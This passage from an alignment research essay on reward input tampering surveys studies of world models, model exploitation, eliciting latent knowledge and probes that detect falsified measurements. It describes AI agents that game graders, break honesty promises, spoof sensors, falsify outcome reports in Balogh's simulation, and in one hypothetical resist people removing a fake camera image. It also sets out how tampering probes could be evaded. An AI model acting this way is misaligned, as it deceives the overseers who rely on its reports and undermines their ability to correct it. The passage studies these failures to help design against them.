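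There is good evidence that capable agents at least contain a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent's policy encodes one if the agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Their procedure offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals and infers from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each state. If P is the true probability of such a step, the estimate is off by at most

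√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11. The choices of an agent that cares only about the next state need reveal nothing about these probabilities.

The original proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state, which matters here because reward input tampering arises only when sensors give partial information. Both proofs show that an outsider could extract a model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses such a model to compare plans.

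*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence of planning in a small network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without an explicit world model. Simple classifiers could predict from the network's internal activity which way it would later push each box. The network abandoned routes that turned out to be blocked, and when the researchers changed the encoded plan, its behaviour changed to match. Planning can therefore develop without anyone building it in. Because nobody chose how this network judges its plans, there is no guarantee that it judges them using its present beliefs about the world.

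Many systems judge plans using a learned estimate of future reward. *Reward Function Design*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, points out that this estimate can differ from the actual reward function on unfamiliar plans. His example is a person who avoids an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would rate the drug highly, but the person rejects the plan because of learned values, before the reward system can respond to the drug. An agent might reject tampering for a similar reason, or attempt it because its estimate rates tampering too highly. Correcting the estimate afterwards may be too late if the plan was to edit the reward function.

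Researchers disagree about whether language models pursue reward. Turner (2025), in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, argues that they mostly don't. In his view, models find unintended ways to appear to satisfy a task, such as hardcoding the answers to tests, without pursuing the reward signal itself. As evidence, he notes that the model in Anthropic's experiment rarely edited its own reward.

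Turner now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that a system would learn about reward too late for reward to become a main goal, but language models already know the concept from their earlier training on text. His evidence also has little bearing on reward input tampering, because he counts fooling a grader with false information as specification gaming.

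Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence on the other side in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents describing opposite grader preferences, then compared how the copies behaved.

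They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Turner had complained that different motives can produce identical behaviour. This experiment addresses that complaint better than reading a model's stated reasoning does, because it changes the model's belief about the grader and measures the effect.

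The result doesn't show that o3 wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish that from seeking approval as a means to something else, and that the same model may be reward-seeking on some kinds of task but not others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as caring about reward itself. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models often learned, without being told to, to exploit loopholes planted in their training environments, including ones that allowed reward tampering. Turner could accept that finding, since it is evidence about behaviour.

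The disagreement affects what model-based rewards could do for such systems. If Turner is right, the reward matters mainly through the habits it strengthens, and a reward that faked observations can't raise would at least not strengthen faking. A model that tracks its grader is harder to make safe this way. Even if the grader computes its verdict from a world model, the tracking model would aim at whatever verdict the grader will reach, and could gain by corrupting the world model. The warning in the 2019 footnote was about the same motive, but concerned the agent's own future beliefs rather than the grader's.

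## Checking that the model is accurate and correctly read

For belief-based rewards, Everitt and colleagues require that the reward function can determine from the belief state whether the task is done. This condition can fail in three ways. The model may predict the wrong outcome, the belief state may lack the relevant fact, or the reward function may misread a belief state that contains it. A designer has to check for each failure separately because they show up in different places.

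### Whether the model predicts the right outcome

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick plans whose reward its model overestimates. *RENEW* (2026) calls this model exploitation, where the agent finds situations that the model gets wrong and gets high returns that do not carry over to the real environment.

Better planning can make this worse. Suppose the self-driving car's model has a one in a thousand chance of badly overrating each plan that ends short of the destination, and that these errors are independent. A car that examines 1,000 such plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the model badly overrates, and the chance rises to 99% if it examines 5,000.

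Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration in *World Models*. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a model on the recordings, and then trained a small controller entirely inside the model. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the modelled monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

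Ha and Schmidhuber could also adjust how random the model's predictions were. With very little randomness, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play at 210. At this setting the modelled monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, which weakens the evidence that the controller was exploiting the model. With much more randomness, which makes the model's flaws harder to exploit, the controller averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

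Recent planners have the same problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested two planning algorithms that revise a plan over many rounds, using published world models. Among problems that a plan from an earlier round would have solved, the final plan failed in 52% of cases in one condition, and in 16% and 7% in two others.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the agent has many policies to choose from. Its definition is broad, because a model counts as exploitable if it ranks any policy above a better one, even if the agent would never choose either. The paper also introduces a looser definition and derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid exploitation in that sense, which is an argument for keeping plans short.

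A designer can test for this failure by carrying out the plans that the planner selects and measuring the results independently. The model's average accuracy on ordinary data does little to rule the failure out, because the planner favors plans that the model gets wrong.

Such cases seem to contradict the 2019 claim by Everitt and colleagues that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its beliefs. They answered that the claim is about the planner and model together, whereas in Ha and Schmidhuber's case the planner alone is the agent and the model is part of its environment. They added that cheating the model may be a fairly benign failure, because it usually leaves the agent ineffective, while an agent that pursues the wrong goal often remains capable.

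This answer works well for the Doom player, which soon dies because its model wrongly predicts that it can put out fireballs, but poorly when the model is wrong only about the sensors. A car's model might be right about roads, traffic and the car's own engine but treat the GPS receiver as infallible. It would correctly predict that exploiting the bug will make the receiver show the destination, and wrongly predict that the car will be there. If the receiver is the car's only evidence of its position, every reading will match the model's prediction, so more data will not correct the mistake.

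A car that spoofs its receiver and then parks is still harmless. But a cleaning robot is about as dangerous as an agent with a delusion box if it earns reward for every minute the floor is clean and its model assumes the camera shows the real floor. Once the robot has put a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera, it has a reason to stop people from removing the photograph, and its model of people and doors is accurate enough to help it do so.

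### Whether the belief state holds the fact

Designers commonly train a world model to predict future observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that representing progress on the task improves those predictions only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress.

The gridworld with fake diamonds passes this check. The agent's view starts clear, so the agent can learn where the real diamond is, and adding a fifth fake clears the view again. To predict accurately what the agent sees after that, the model must retain information about the real diamond while fakes cover the lens. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a suitable reward function could use this information to encourage the real task.

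Model-based rewards can fail in the gridworld if its rules change slightly. Suppose one visit to the special tile permanently covers the agent's whole view with diamonds. The agent then sees the same thing wherever the real diamond is. A model that still tracks the real diamond makes the same predictions as one that has stopped tracking it, so training on prediction doesn't favor the first. If the model stops tracking the diamond, the same belief state represents both a world where the diamond is in the goal area and a world where it isn't, so no reward function over belief states can score the two differently.

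The agent's history still records the visit to the tile, so a reward function computed from the whole history could withhold the reward. Hibbard's preference for short programs may also help. The rule that a diamond stays where it is until something pushes it already explains what the agent saw before the visit, and a program that drops the rule afterwards would probably be longer. A neural network with limited memory has no similar bias toward continuing to represent the diamond. If a thief had replaced the diamond with a perfect copy before the agent first looked, the history would not reveal the swap, though that would be bad luck rather than tampering.

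A reward function could partly solve this problem by detecting the tampering at the moment of the visit, when the model has to represent what the agent is doing to its lens to predict the sudden change in the view. But the 2021 objective scores each belief state separately and adds up the results, so detecting the tampering at one step does not prevent reward at later steps. The designer would have to make the penalty larger than everything the agent could gain afterwards, or give the reward function a memory of earlier steps.

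This failure never appears as a prediction error. To find it, someone has to know the diamond's true position from another source, train a classifier to predict it from the belief state, and see whether even that classifier fails.

### Whether the reward function reads the right fact

Even when the belief state contains the relevant fact, the reward function has to be tied to that fact. The reward must depend on "a diamond is in the goal area" and not on "the camera shows a diamond in the goal area". Everitt and colleagues conceded in 2019 that an agent is likely to represent the condition of its sensors together with the rest of the world, and that there may be no clear boundary between the two. Hibbard's method of matching a written specification to the model has the same problem.

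The 2021 version is more hopeful. The agent has no reason to tamper with its model, so the relation between states and belief states stays stable, and people could in principle learn to interpret the beliefs. This stability helps, but it doesn't mean that anyone has worked out how to do so.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed this problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They describe the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions with the best-rated footage. Some of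 these actions are too complicated for people to follow, and the chosen actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

One proposed answer is to add a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases they cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

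- A direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's own variables and puts it into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator looks for the diamond among those points and reports that it is, for example, in the robber's bag.
- A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Both give the right answer in every training case, so the training data cannot distinguish them. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake. When a plan fakes the camera image well enough to fool a person, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, so a reward based on its answers would bring back the incentive to tamper.

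The counterexample shows that the method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, and they say it is not obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. A designer could try to find out by experimenting with their particular system.

The same ambiguity affects the classifiers that reward Tharwat and colleagues' robot. In the demonstrations used to train them, a finished task also looks finished, so we cannot tell from them whether a classifier has learned to detect that a task is finished or only that it looks finished.

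### Detecting false measurements from inside a model

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the problem into a test for language models. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden true answer. In a trusted set of simple examples, the measurements always match the truth. In a larger untrusted set, all the measurements are sometimes positive even though the true answer is no. The task is to separate these fake positives from real ones without seeing any true answers from the untrusted set.

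In the largest dataset, short Python programs add, remove or replace objects in a "vault" that starts with a diamond in it. The measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the program takes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and overwrites the code for the other two measurements. The other three datasets use stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, texts edited according to a list of conditions, and functions that may pass their tests while being wrong.

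Roger and colleagues first trained each model to predict the measurements, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's internal activity. One of their best methods uses failed tampering. When a program falsifies only some of the measurements, they disagree, so a probe can learn to recognize tampering from those cases and then check for it where all the measurements agree.

Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, where 0.5 is chance. On the diamond programs, this probe scored 0.93 and two other methods scored 0.91 and 0.89, all below a probe trained on the true answers. The methods did worse on the stories and the edited texts, and none beat the simplest baselines on the functions.

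The poor result on the functions is weak evidence about how well a model's beliefs can be read, because the models could barely predict the measurements and did badly even when trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues give this as the main reason for the low scores. A probe can't find an answer that the model never worked out, so a designer should check that the model is accurate and has the information it needs before attributing a poor result to the probe.

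The models were small, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and the examples were artificial. A more serious limitation for model-based rewards is that Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, so no agent was trying to get past the probe. On the diamond programs, they set a cut-off intended to let 5% of the fakes through, and 3.8% got through. That error rate is good enough for cleaning up a dataset, but it is much less reassuring when the probe's output is the reward, because the agent then searches for whatever the probe misses.

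Training against the probe could also remove the evidence the probe learns from. Roger and colleagues expect that an agent with an incentive to avoid signs of tampering would mostly produce genuine successes and complete deceptions, with few of the half-failed tampering attempts that made their best method work. They suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a copy of the model to tamper in a safer setting. Both would give the probe more training data, but the examples may not resemble the deceptions a stronger agent finds.

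### Experiments with agents that can tamper

Everitt and colleagues called for experiments that turn their designs into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible. Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tests part of the idea in a small simulation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" towards people, and Balogh studies how a "child" agent could first learn to care about others.

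In the simulation, people ask for water and the child must serve them within two steps, although it earns more from a task of its own. A separate measure rates how acceptable each action is for the person affected, from 0 to 1. The child may take only actions rated at least 0.5, or the best-rated ones if none reaches that level. After training, Balogh added an action called "hide", which pays well, leaves the person without water and falsifies the evidence. He tested two variants:

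- The report of the outcome always reads "fine", while the person's actual state remains visible.
- The waiting person disappears from the child's view, and nobody records that the child missed the deadline.

When the measure was learned from reports, it rated hiding highest in the false-report variant, and the child hid at almost every step. The real rate of harm was 0.264 per step, about 22 times the unavoidable level, while the reported rate was zero. In the disappearing-person variant, unobserved failures to serve someone accounted for a rate of 0.240. When the measure was based on the person's state, harm stayed at the unavoidable level of about 0.012 in both variants.

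This supports basing judgements on states instead of reports, but the simulation makes the reading problem easy. Balogh supplied the rules for what counts as harm, and one of them treats a request that vanishes unserved as a failure, which happens to catch the disappearing person. Balogh acknowledges that the method would not catch a child that could fake the relief itself, which is closer to what a robot does with a photograph of a clean floor. The measure also restricts the child's actions, whereas a belief-based reward is what the agent maximises.

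Balogh also calculates how much false reporting the measure can absorb. Let ℓ be the correct rating of a harmful action, and let f be the share of the training signal that comes from reports rating everything 1. The measure settles at

(1 − f)ℓ + f

and the harmful action becomes acceptable when this reaches 0.5, which happens at f = (0.5 − ℓ)/(1 − ℓ). Failing to serve someone has a correct rating of 0.2, so the limit is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Giving someone poisoned water has a rating of 0, so the limit is 0.5. A trained network matched both limits to within 0.003, although the proof covers only a measure stored as a table of values.

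Exceeding the limit caused harm only after a delay. In runs with f between 0.40 and 0.55, wrong choices became noticeable 129 to 535 steps after the measure began permitting them, because the child's policy first had to discover the newly permitted action. A designer who watches only for harmful behaviour would therefore notice the fault late. The limits also assume a fixed share of false reports, but an agent that can produce more of them could raise that share.

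A fuller test would let the agent interfere with the feedback that trains the reward function. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a platform for this, built on an internal DeepMind simulator and intended as a "unit test" for incentives to tamper. The platform has no protected reward channel, so all feedback reaches the agent through physical objects in the simulated world, such as a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents the current reward. Pushing one block corrupts the current value, while pushing the other also corrupts every later value. The platform keeps the true reward separately and uses it only to evaluate the agent.

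A designer could reward an agent in REALab for collecting apples by computing the reward from the agent's belief about how many it has collected. Pushing the blocks would then no longer raise the reward directly. But the reward function would first have to learn which belief states mean "collected", and any labels people supplied for this would also arrive through blocks the agent can move.
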